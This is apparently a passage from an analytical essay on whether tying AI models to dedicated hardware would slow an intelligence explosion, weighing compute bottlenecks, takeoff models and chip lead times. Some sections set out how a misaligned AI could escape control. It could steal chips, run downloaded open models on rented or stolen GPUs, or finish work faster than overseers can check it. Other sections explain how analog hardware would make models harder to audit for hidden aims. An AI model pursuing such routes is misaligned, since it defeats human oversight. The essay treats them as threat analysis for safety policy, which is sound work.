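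If analog hardware did cut power use a hundredfold for large AI models, outsiders could no longer rely on power use to notice a large cluster. A cluster equal to 100,000 H100s would need about 1.1 megawatts, roughly what 900 American homes use, instead of 110 megawatts.

Manufacturing might also be harder to monitor. Making a GPU requires a clean room and extremely precise equipment, but researchers can make a nanowire network by putting a drop of liquid containing the wires on an insulating surface. Each network comes out different, which would make it mortal. Rager and Webster worry that manufacturers might eventually sell kits for making this hardware, first to researchers and later to hobbyists, and that governments would struggle to monitor its production. Self-assembling hardware could be very hard to copy and still undermine the assumption that making hardware is slow and visible.

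As far as the evidence shows, none of this is close to happening. When Rager and Webster wrote, the networks had mainly short-term memory, and they knew of no algorithm that could train one just by changing its wires and junctions. They acknowledged that neuromorphic hardware might develop too slowly to affect how AGI turns out, and that making it might require expensive equipment after all. The memristors in the bear experiment came from conventional chip manufacturing, so they would be no easier to make in secret than other chips.

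Their concern about inspection applies to other analog hardware too. Researchers studying a digital model can record all of its internal activity, or change a single weight and rerun the same input, changing nothing else. They can do this on a copy while the original stays in use. On an analog device without reading circuits, they could observe only the inputs and outputs, and slight noise would change the results even when they repeated a test. Rager and Webster note that models that are hard to interpret are hard to audit, and that a random tangle of wires poses a particular problem. The connections that would let a safety researcher look for hidden aims are largely the same ones that would let a thief measure the weights, so a developer that removed them to prevent copying would make its own AI much harder to check.

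## How far does compute decide the speed of takeoff?

Tying a model to its hardware can slow takeoff only if a fast takeoff requires extra compute. Better software also improves AI, and people disagree mainly about how much improvement it could bring if the number of chips stayed fixed. The answer depends largely on how much AI research relies on big experiments, and there is little public data on that.

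### More hardware, better hardware and better software

Barrett and Baum's *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* distinguishes three ways for an AI to rise from roughly human level to superintelligence. It can run on more hardware, design faster hardware, or develop better software. Any of these could produce a "hard" takeoff, too fast for people to intervene, or a "soft" one, which leaves them time. Barrett and Baum mention that an AI might not add hardware gradually, because if it could reach more chips than its designers intended, it might reach much of the world's supply at once. Such a sudden gain now seems unlikely unless a developer supplies the chips, because scattered stolen machines work poorly as a cluster.

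Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes two hardware loops in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* In one, AI designs better chips, and in the other, AI and robots build more of them. Both depend on factories. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that software improves faster. A developer can put an improved AI to work on research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually has to wait years for manufacturing and construction.

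Gains in hardware and software multiply each other. If new software needs half as many operations for the same work, a developer can run twice as many copies of a model on the same chips. With ten times as many chips as well, it can run twenty times as many. Researchers call compute multiplied by software efficiency "effective compute". If chip production stopped, effective compute would keep growing as long as software kept improving.

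### The overhang argument

Carl Shulman made an early version of the overhang argument in a November 2008 blog post, "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff". He argued that once a project could run computer simulations of human brains faster than real brains work, it could simulate its own engineers, who would then improve the simulations. They might also invent new ways to get money and other resources. Because the simulated engineers would be software, the project could have as many of them as its computers could run, and it could rent more computers.

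Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes the speed of takeoff more generally, as the effort that goes into improving an AI divided by how hard the AI is to improve. Suppose computers have been getting cheaper for years, and human-level AI is missing only an idea about software. When somebody finds the idea, there will already be enough hardware to run a vast number of copies, so for a while the developer can improve the AI easily, just by adding machines. But if the software comes before hardware is that plentiful, the first human-level AI will need all the hardware its developer can afford, and the developer will have to wait for more.

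By this reasoning, takeoff is slower if human-level AI arrives early, when computers are still weak. Some people concluded that the world should develop AI as fast as possible, so that the most advanced models would always use a large share of the available hardware. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues against this conclusion. It notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving fast and then hurried to build far more computing hardware, though anyone worried about an overhang would presumably want fewer chips.

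The supplement's main objection is that intelligence probably has thresholds. The change from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence was gradual by human standards but too quick by evolutionary standards for other animals to adapt. An AI that needed a large share of the world's compute might still be clever enough to discover better algorithms and chip designs. A thousand AIs, each thinking much faster than people, could soon follow. Keeping the overhang small up to that point would not have prevented the jump.

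The comparison with chimpanzees is weakened by the difference in brain size. A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, so human ancestors gained hardware as well as better "software". The supplement's other example, the change from pre-industrial to industrial society, is more useful because people's brains hardly changed in that time. It suggests that an enormous gain in ability is possible on fixed hardware, though the industrial gain depended on millions of people building on one another's work over generations.

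The supplement also argues that AI could become much more efficient, because a modern data centre uses as much power as a small city, while a person uses only as much as a large light bulb. But a data centre runs many copies of a model at once. If 100,000 chips using 110 megawatts can run a million copies, each copy uses about 110 watts, roughly the same as a person. So the comparison doesn't show that large efficiency gains are possible, although they may well be.

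Technology has sometimes advanced in sudden jumps. Researchers at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, looked at about 40 technological trends and found ten clear jumps that each equalled more than a century of earlier progress. One came with the first nuclear weapons, which released far more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives because they used a different physical process. Another came with the *Great Eastern*, an 1858 ship that was much bigger than any before it. AI could jump in either way, through a new idea or through somebody using far more compute than anyone had before. The study can't show how common jumps are, though, because the researchers chose trends where they thought they might find some.

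### Why AI research needs compute

A developer with unlimited AI researchers would still need chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers shortages of compute for training new models, for running the AI researchers, and for experiments. Most of the dispute is about experiments. If testing an idea takes 1,000 chips for a day, a developer with 100,000 chips for experiments can test 100 ideas a day, whether it has a thousand researchers or a billion. More researchers could still help by choosing better ideas, testing them on smaller models, or stopping failed experiments early, but these ways of saving compute may run out.

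Economists describe such situations with a formula for combining two inputs:

Y = (aC^p + (1 − a)L^p)^(1/p).

Here Y is research output, C is compute, and L is research labour, whether human or AI. The weight a, between 0 and 1, reflects how much compute matters compared with labour, and p reflects how easily one input can replace the other. At p = 1, the formula is a weighted sum, so enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. As p falls, the two become harder to substitute for each other, and at very low values output depends only on whichever input is scarcer.

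When p is below zero, there is a ceiling. As L grows, L^p shrinks towards zero, so the labour term disappears and output approaches

Y = a^(1/p) × C.

In the table, a is 0.5 and compute stays at 1. Labour also starts at 1, so today's output is 1 and the other figures show how many times faster research becomes. At p = 0, the formula becomes the square root of C × L.

| p | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited labour |
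|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No ceiling |

The ceiling rises in proportion to compute, so at p = −0.2, ten times as much compute would raise it from 32 to 320. Extra chips can also run more AI researchers, so they increase both inputs. If p is well below zero, an AI that has automated research will soon depend on getting more chips, much as the overhang argument assumes. If p is zero or higher, research can keep speeding up without more chips, as long as new ideas don't become too hard to find.

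The result is also very sensitive to a, which gets less attention. Setting a to 0.5 assumes that 1% more compute would speed up today's research as much as 1% more labour. With p still at −0.2, the ceiling is about 3 if a is 0.8 and 3,125 if a is 0.2. If AI companies are mainly short of good researchers now, a is low, and research could speed up a great deal before compute held it back.

### The dispute over software alone

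Epoch AI argued for a low ceiling in a post that Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes and tries to answer. Economists have estimated p at about −0.4 for labour and machinery in American manufacturing. If AI research were similar, unlimited AI researchers could make it only about six times as fast. Epoch AI acknowledged that it knew of no good estimate for AI research. Estimates for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between about 2 and 100 times the current speed.

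Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought essay, gives several reasons to expect a higher ceiling in AI research. The economic estimates usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, so applying them to a thousandfold increase is a huge extrapolation. The estimates also account for extra workers but not for smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI would progress six times faster if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median employee.

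Davidson also argues that better software lets developers run more experiments on the same chips. If a model of a given ability takes half as much compute to train, a developer can run twice as many experiments on such models. C therefore grows even when the number of chips doesn't. A sceptic can reply that the important experiments are those close in size to the largest training runs, and that these don't take any less compute, because developers use the better software to train larger models. Davidson answers that the world can run fewer experiments of this size than it could ten years ago, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute. Progress in algorithms didn't slow down over that period, as it should have if those experiments were essential.

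This is probably Davidson's strongest argument, but the world's total compute for small and medium-sized experiments grew enormously in those ten years, and many more people were working on AI. Progress may have continued because of that growth. If so, it doesn't show what would happen if compute stopped growing.

Davidson also thinks a ceiling below 10 is implausible and one below 30 rather unlikely. This is a judgment informed by conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help, not a measurement. He therefore expects p to be between −0.2 and 0. He argues that the exact value within that range makes little difference until AI has multiplied research labour many times over. Judging by the table, it matters somewhat earlier than he implies, since a thousand times the labour makes research 10 times as fast at p = −0.2 and 32 times as fast at p = 0. But even a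 tenfold speed-up would be drastic. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily labour can replace compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. For every 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute, the companies' compute per employee rose by 2.58% on average. That corresponds to a p of about 0.6, which means labour can replace compute fairly easily and there is no ceiling on how much extra labour can speed up research. In the formula with a = 0.5, a thousand times the labour would make research about 330 times as fast.

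Whitfill and Wu then repeated the calculation using the number of experiments near the size of the largest training runs instead of the amount of compute, and the result reversed. Compute had become cheaper, but each of these experiments had become much more expensive because the models had grown. On this measure, labour and compute can hardly replace each other, and a thousand times the labour would produce almost no gain. Software could then keep accelerating only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because it would mean that a fixed number of human researchers could also cause an explosion.

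The data can't settle which version is right. They consist of only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Lacking better figures, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used one-third as much compute for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. That amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason. The companies could presumably produce a much better estimate, since they know how they divide their compute.

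Even without a compute ceiling, software progress could slow because ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues describe this with r, the returns to research effort, which compares how fast better software expands the AI research workforce with how fast the remaining problems get harder. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Studies of three areas of AI research gave central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and there were no other bottlenecks, progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half of full automation.

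"Nothing else got in the way" is a strong condition, since Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more and that work AI can't yet do could hold up the rest. They call the evidence on compute mixed. Researchers can already learn something about large models from very small experiments, but nobody knows whether that will still work as models grow.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research as a set of tasks, some of which only people can do. In the model, better technology lets the same chips do more research and also shrinks the share of tasks that need people. The tasks are complements, so a surplus of work on some can't make up for a shortage on others. If AI became more efficient but couldn't do any new tasks, more and more research would have to wait for the same few people. The model leaves out compute for experiments,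 so in practice research could be short of both people and compute.

### Is AI research already speeding up?

By late 2026, AI was doing a substantial part of the research at leading companies. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that AI completed 26% of its research and development work in August with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. This should let researchers observe some of the effects they had only been modelling.

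The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, whose answers are easy to check.

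Bot Mutiny's news summary *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. Since October 2025, the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

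METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. This counts against the idea that AI can speed up only when its developer gives it much more hardware, but training compute is only part of what research uses. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had good reason to expand its compute for experiments as AI made its researchers more productive. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to

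labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

If both inputs double, progress becomes twice as fast, with labour contributing a factor of 1.46 and compute a factor of 1.37. Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once this growth in research compute is counted. The argument is plausible, but it relies on what Anthropic had an incentive to do, and figures for the company's actual research compute would be much better evidence.

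METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, sees this as a sign that AI might fully take over its own improvement within a year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that simply extending the trend would lead to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. But a doubling of the pace is very weak evidence of where the compute ceiling is, because research would speed up by similar amounts at this stage with a severe bottleneck or none. In the table above, ten times the labour makes research between 1.8 and 3.2 times as fast, whatever the value of p.

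Another sign of acceleration is that pretraining loss has started to fall faster. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports OpenAI's results for 13 models since GPT-3.5 on the same sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. If loss is measured in natural logarithms, the probability that a typical model gives to the right token used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

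*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that loss doesn't reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Much of the progress before 2026 came from that stage, so loss alone doesn't show that OpenAI's models are becoming more capable seven times as fast. By April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* had found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, and attributed it to models that reason before they answer.

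The LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation for the change in loss in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied the research accumulated in that time all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had similarly described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. By then the company also had far more chips than its earlier pretraining runs had used, so it could quickly train several larger models. If this is right, the sudden fall in loss came partly from a compute overhang. OpenAI already had the chips, and once it knew how to use them, progress that might have been spread over two years arrived in a few months.

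Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in AI capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were the most capable in the world at the time. If a chip peaks at 10^15 operations per second and achieves 30% of this in training, the 1.19 million H100-equivalents that Anthropic was using at the end of 2025 could perform 10^26 operations in about three days. So if Anthropic knew how to make a much better model, it could train one without acquiring more chips.

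Developers use a lot of compute to discover better algorithms, and Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. When Anthropic trains a better model with the same number of operations, the improvement counts as algorithmic progress, even if finding it took thousands of experiments. So the large contribution from algorithms doesn't show that progress would continue at the same speed if the supply of chips were fixed.

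Some algorithms also work better at larger scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) imagines a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations but four times as efficient in one of 10^25. Someone who measured only the larger run would credit the whole fourfold gain to software, although most of it depends on the extra compute. Davidson concludes that such techniques weaken the case for an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, but probably only a little, because he guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, and compute doesn't grow enough in that time to distort the result much.

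### What an 18-month takeoff assumes about compute

The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and scenarios about advanced AI, estimates that takeoff would last 18 months at full speed. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) explains that this period starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The estimate is a judgment about the future, while METR's figures describe past progress.

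Gan built a model around this estimate that makes it possible to separate the effects of compute and software. A developer's compute doubles every six months, so it grows eightfold during takeoff. Better AI also makes research ten times as fast by the end, for the same amount of compute. Suppose that quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research, a relationship that Gan uses as an illustration. Changing one assumption at a time then gives these results:

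| Assumption | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Compute doubles every six months and AI speeds up research | 18 months |
| Compute stays at its starting level | 32 months |
| Compute grows but AI gets no better at research | 30 months |
| Compute stays the same and AI gets no better at research | 81 months |
| Compute increases tenfold at the start, then grows as before | 8 months |

In this model, growing compute and improving AI shorten takeoff by about the same amount. Freezing compute adds 14 months to an 18-month takeoff but wouldn't prevent superintelligence. A sudden tenfold increase in compute, which a developer might get by moving chips from other work, shortens takeoff by ten months. An overhang at the start of takeoff therefore matters nearly as much as all the growth in compute that follows.

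These figures depend heavily on the assumed relationship between compute and research speed. If research speed rose in direct proportion to compute, takeoff with frozen compute would last about 61 months instead of 32. If doubling research speed took 16 times as much compute, takeoff would last only about 24 months. The model also lacks the earlier formula's ceiling. With such a ceiling, freezing compute could lengthen the last part of takeoff much more.

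## Would dedicated hardware slow takeoff or prevent sudden jumps?

Dedicated hardware could slow takeoff mainly by preventing a sudden increase in compute at the start, such as the tenfold increase in Gan's model. Whether it would do so depends on the world's whole stock of chips, especially on how many a new AI model could use.

### The largest immediate jump in compute

Let u be the share of the world's AI compute that a model already uses, and r the share that somebody could switch to it without making any new chips. The largest immediate increase in the model's compute is then

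J = (u + r) / u.

Suppose a model uses 5% of the world's AI compute and could run on all the rest. Then r, the share it could still take over, is 95%, and J, the factor by which its compute could jump, is 20. If 90% of the world's AI compute is instead in chips that can run only other models, the model can take over only another 5%, so r is 5% and J is 2. Growing beyond that would require manufacturing more chips that can run it. For a hard-wired model that exists only on its own chips, all of them already running, r is zero and J is 1.

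No developer could get every suitable chip. Google is probably the company best placed to make a large switch by itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total. Roughly 4 million of these were probably running at the end of 2025, when Google DeepMind was using about 1.58 million. Giving DeepMind all 4 million would have meant a J of about 2.5, but Epoch AI notes that about half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which has outside customers. Similarly, cloud companies sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on chips that add perhaps 25% to each developer's compute, but the developer may be unable to reallocate these chips to research, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

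A low J can also be misleading, because it measures growth only relative to the starting point. If 10% of the world's compute is general-purpose and can run a new model, and the developer is testing the model on 0.01%, J is 1,000. That 10% would be 1.6 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably running at the end of 2025. This is about as much as DeepMind was using, and enough for 16 million copies at the earlier estimate of ten per chip. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. At that rate, even if the general-purpose share stayed at 10%, it would grow to nearly 5 million H100-equivalents a year later.

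### How long new chips take

Once a model has used up r, it can grow only after somebody has designed, made and installed more chips. Making the silicon wafer takes roughly three months. Epoch AI assumes that an AI chip goes on sale about 10 weeks after the factory finishes the wafer, with a range of 8 to 14 weeks. Testing and cutting the wafer take one to four weeks, and packaging, which joins the chip to its memory, takes most of the rest. Installation takes between a few weeks and three months, judging by CoreWeave's experience. The table adds these up, using 12 weeks for the wafer and 3 to 13 weeks for installation.

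| Way of gaining compute | Design | Fabrication and packaging | Installation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load the model onto existing GPUs | None | None | None | Hours to days |
| Make more chips for the same hard-wired model | None | 22 weeks | 3–13 weeks | 6–8 months |
| Make hard-wired chips for a new model | 8 weeks | 22 weeks | 3–13 weeks | 8–10 months |
| Develop a chip for a new architecture | 16 months | About 14 months, with testing and installation | (included) | About 2.5 years |

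The third row depends on what Taalas means by two months. SiliconANGLE describes the two months as the time to tape-out, when designers send the finished design to the factory, so fabrication would take additional time. If the two months include fabrication, as The Next Platform understood, the total is only three to five months, but that probably requires a stock of partly finished wafers.

The last row is based on Jalapeño, OpenAI's first in-house chip. OpenAI (2026) reports nine months from initial design to tape-out. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months from the team's first hiring in mid-2024 to tape-out, which would put tape-out in late 2025. OpenAI planned the first deployment for the end of 2026, about two and a half years after hiring began, even with plenty of money and its own AI models to help.

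Factory capacity may be less of an obstacle than these delays. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 60 chips the size of Taalas's HC1. A million copies of a large model might run on 125,000 hard-wired chips, which would take 2,500 wafers if 50 chips on each wafer work. Epoch AI estimates that the world's factories finished about 640,000 wafers of the 5-nanometre class in the last quarter of 2025. So a developer that secured factory capacity would mostly be waiting for the factory to process its wafers.

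Persuading the factory could be hard at present. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* reports that the largest cloud companies want to install more AI chips, but factories can't make enough advanced logic and memory. One of the tightest limits is on the 3-nanometre process at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips. HC1 avoids much of this shortage because it uses an older 6-nanometre process and keeps its weights and working data on the chip itself. This is a problem for the safety argument, because if hard-wired chips come from factories that GPU makers aren't competing for, they add to the world's AI compute without reducing the number of GPUs.

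Gan's model gives a rough idea of how the size of the jump and the wait for new chips would affect takeoff. The assumptions are the same as before except where noted in the table.

| Assumption | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| No jump at the start | 18 months |
| J = 20 | 6 months |
| J = 2 | 14 months |
| J = 2, then no new chips for eight months | 18 months |
| No jump, and each improvement in AI reaches the chips that do research eight months late | 25 months |

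Reducing J from 20 to 2 adds eight months, and the wait for new chips adds about four more. The last row shows a separate effect that occurs when the AI doing the research is hard-wired. A better model can't help until its chips arrive, which slows the feedback from better AI to faster research. But a developer could avoid that delay by using GPUs for research and hard-wired chips only for customers.

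### The chips left for training

Developers would still have to keep some general-purpose chips, because hard-wired chips can't train a model. If OpenAI had moved all its inference to dedicated chips in 2025, it would still have had almost 900,000 H100-equivalents for research and development. OpenAI would train any successor on those general-purpose chips and could run it there as soon as training ended. A successor that started on 1% of them would have a J of 100.

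Nobody can easily make a chip that trains a model but can't run it. In each step of training, the chip runs the model on some data and then computes how to adjust the weights. Reinforcement learning also requires the model to generate a lot of text. A rule that developers may use the pool only for training would therefore depend on inspection, since the hardware wouldn't enforce it.

Supporters of binding can reply that this pool is much smaller than the whole fleet and is already in use. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If OpenAI filled the pool with copies of a new model, those copies could do AI research, but few chips would be left to test their ideas. This is a fair point if research depends heavily on experiments. If all its chips were general-purpose, OpenAI could instead run the copies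 on its old inference chips and keep the experiments going.

The inference chips that companies are making would do little to reduce r. *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (Axios, 2026) reports that Jalapeño is for inference rather than training. OpenAI designed it to work with all large language models, so the company could load a successor onto every Jalapeño it had. Taalas's hard-wired chips are much more restrictive, but the chipmaker AMD is acquiring Taalas and, according to SiliconANGLE, wants the chips to work next to its GPUs in the same racks. An operator of such a rack would also have general-purpose chips available.

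### What a bound model can still do

A model that can't move to other chips can still use them. When Claude helped to factor RSA-896, the idle GPUs ran a factoring program that didn't require Claude's weights. OpenAI used its models to speed up parts of Jalapeño's design. A bound model can also earn money. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and the company was reportedly raising its quarterly spending on compute from about $3 billion to $6 billion. Customers would have paid just as much for a hard-wired Claude, and Anthropic could have spent the money on GPUs for its successor.

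A model acting without permission would have similar options. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) uses "free energy" to mean opportunities that an AI could exploit to gain power, including chips that nobody has hacked, secured or bid up in price. Byrnes expects the process to be self-reinforcing, because an AI that steals some chips becomes better at getting more. Binding would interrupt this, because the AI couldn't run on the chips it stole.

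The best argument for binding is that a model gains less from running other programs on a chip than from running a copy of itself there. A factoring program only factors numbers, and somebody has to notice when it fails and decide what to do next. A bound model has a fixed number of copies to supervise such programs. To get more models as capable as itself, it would have to train a new one, which takes a large cluster and probably weeks or months. If it had aims of its own, it would also need to ensure that the new model shared them, which might be as hard for it as it is for people.

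But a bound model could gain compute more quickly by downloading an open model such as Kimi K2.6, installing it on whatever GPUs it could rent or steal, and giving the copies instructions. The copies would be less capable than the bound model, which would limit what they could do without help. The protection that binding gives therefore depends on how far the best bound model is ahead of the best model anyone can download.

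### Faster copies

Hard-wiring limits the number of copies but can make each one much faster. At the earlier estimate of 100,000 to a million tokens per hour of human work, a 40-hour week takes 4 million to 40 million tokens. A copy that writes 50 tokens per second needs 22 hours to nine days to produce that many. At 12,000 tokens per second, the speed Taalas gave for DeepSeek R1, it needs 6 to 56 minutes.

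The speed of each copy makes little difference for work that many copies can share, since a hard-wired chip and a GPU produce similar total output. Speed matters when each step depends on the one before, as in a long proof or a search for the cause of a software fault. A million slow copies can't finish such a task sooner by dividing it up. People also have less time to react to a fast copy. An overseer who checks every hour would see a slow model's work several times before it finished a project, but might find that a fast model had already finished by the first check.

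The owner could slow the chips down, as the LessWrong commenter suggested for an AGI on special hardware. But companies buy these chips for their speed, so they would need a strong reason to give it up. Some research would stay slow anyway, because an AI that thinks faster can't shorten a month-long training run. The extra speed would help most in mathematics and programming, where results come quickly, and least in work that depends on large experiments.

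### Improvement that arrives in steps

Dedicated hardware could turn gradual progress into sudden steps. The Next Web's *‘No one-size-fits-all’: AMD buys a startup that etches AI models into silicon* reports that new models now arrive almost monthly. A GPU user can run each one within days. If chips for a new model take eight to ten months, a user of hard-wired chips gets all the improvement from that period at once. The average pace is no faster, but each step is several times as large, which is close to the capability jump that tying models to hardware was supposed to prevent. Low-rank adapters could smooth the steps only a little.

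The number of copies might also rise in steps. A developer with 100,000 chips for a model could receive 300,000 more and switch them all on within weeks, quadrupling the model's compute. Finished chips in a warehouse count towards r, so a stockpile is a compute overhang even if the chips can run only one model.

Dedicated hardware would give people advance notice of a new model, because the developer has to settle the weights months before the chips arrive. Testers could examine the model on GPUs during those months, and could also ask for the chips to go into service in small batches. The notice is useful only if a bad test result can stop the launch, and by then the developer would have paid for chips that can't run any other model. A developer with GPUs loses much less by postponing a faulty model, because it can keep running the old one on the same machines.

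Outsiders might know less about the best models in the meantime. The developer could use its newest model privately on its training chips, while the hard-wired chips serving the public ran a model from the previous year. A government that judged progress by what customers could use would be many months behind.

### A new kind of algorithm

All of this assumes that future AI will resemble today's language models. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues that language models will never become superintelligent and that somebody will eventually find a far more efficient learning algorithm, closer to the brain's. Byrnes guesses that a human-level AI of this kind would need only about one gaming GPU, even for training. It would go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent in two years at most, after no more than about 30 person-years of research.

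Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain, which shows that a single, fairly compact design can learn farming, science and engineering. That is good evidence that an efficient algorithm exists, but much weaker evidence of how quickly people would complete one. A reader of the post objected that the brain might rely on about 20 separate innovations, each hard to find. Byrnes also expected language models to remain research aids comparable to code editors, which looks less plausible now that AI does a substantial part of the research at leading companies. But language models could find the new algorithm, so their success doesn't rule it out.

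Another reader asked whether such an algorithm could run on GPUs or would need new hardware. Byrnes replied that GPUs wouldn't be ideal but would work well enough after some software development, which researchers would probably do early, before anyone else took the algorithm seriously. He noted that GPUs were originally for graphics and that people already run many kinds of AI on them besides deep neural networks. A second participant agreed that GPUs are well suited to trying out new algorithms, as long as these apply the same instruction to many pieces of data at once. A third also expected that researchers could translate the algorithm into a form that ran efficiently on GPUs or TPUs, but said that devising and implementing the translation might take years if the original form was very inefficient.

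Byrnes's answer seems more likely to be right, partly because researchers look for new algorithms using the chips they have. If an algorithm ran terribly on GPUs, it would produce poor results in early tests, and researchers might abandon it before learning what it could do. The algorithms they keep will mostly be ones that run tolerably well on GPUs.

Takeoff could be slower if most chips ran only transformers. In an online argument about Sam Altman's plans for chip factories, an engineer who works on AI accelerators claimed that most new chips would suit large transformers of a particular size and precision. A superintelligence with a different structure would then probably be unable to use them. If this is right, r would be small for a new algorithm, and the rest of its compute would have to come from chips not yet designed. At Jalapeño's pace, those would take two and a half years, which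 is longer than Byrnes's whole takeoff.

Another participant replied that factories are flexible and will make whatever sells best. Building more factories for specialised chips also makes general-purpose chips cheaper, because older factories have more spare capacity and their suppliers' costs fall. So the number of GPUs could rise even as their share of the total fell, and the number matters more if an algorithm needs very few GPUs.

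The answer depends mainly on how few chips a human-level AI would need. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, also by Byrnes, estimates that 10^14 operations per second are more than enough to match the brain's useful computation. By this estimate, a chip that peaks at 10^15 operations per second and achieves 10% of that would support one human-level AI. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argued that brains depend on moving signals between a vast number of connections, which GPUs do badly, and that a GPU setup "cant just reconfigure itself" if a problem needs particular hardware. The commenter also repeated a chatbot's unchecked estimate that matching the brain would take 5,000 GPUs.

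| GPUs needed for one human-level AI | All 16 million H100-equivalents can run it | Only 10% can run it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 million copies | 1.6 million copies |
| 5,000 | 3,200 copies | 320 copies |

In both rows, dedicated hardware reduces the number of copies tenfold. At 5,000 GPUs per copy, that might matter a great deal, because the remaining 320 human-level researchers would be fewer than a large AI company employs. At one GPU per copy, 1.6 million would remain, and even tying 99% of AI chips to other models would leave 160,000. Gaming cards would add to these totals, which count only AI chips. By early 2023, people had reportedly bought about 130,000 of the card that Byrnes used as a yardstick. Byrnes concludes that an overhang of this kind already exists. If the estimate is right, tying future chips to specific models would come too late to remove it.

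### Three possible fleets

The following table compares three fleets for a model that starts with 5% of the world's AI compute. The middle fleet assumes that half of all compute is in dedicated inference chips, as if every company divided its work the way OpenAI did in 2025. With that fleet, the model's tenfold jump in compute would still shorten Gan's takeoff from 18 months to eight, so dedicated inference chips alone would not slow takeoff much.

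| Fleet | Immediate jump | Later growth | What would defeat the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
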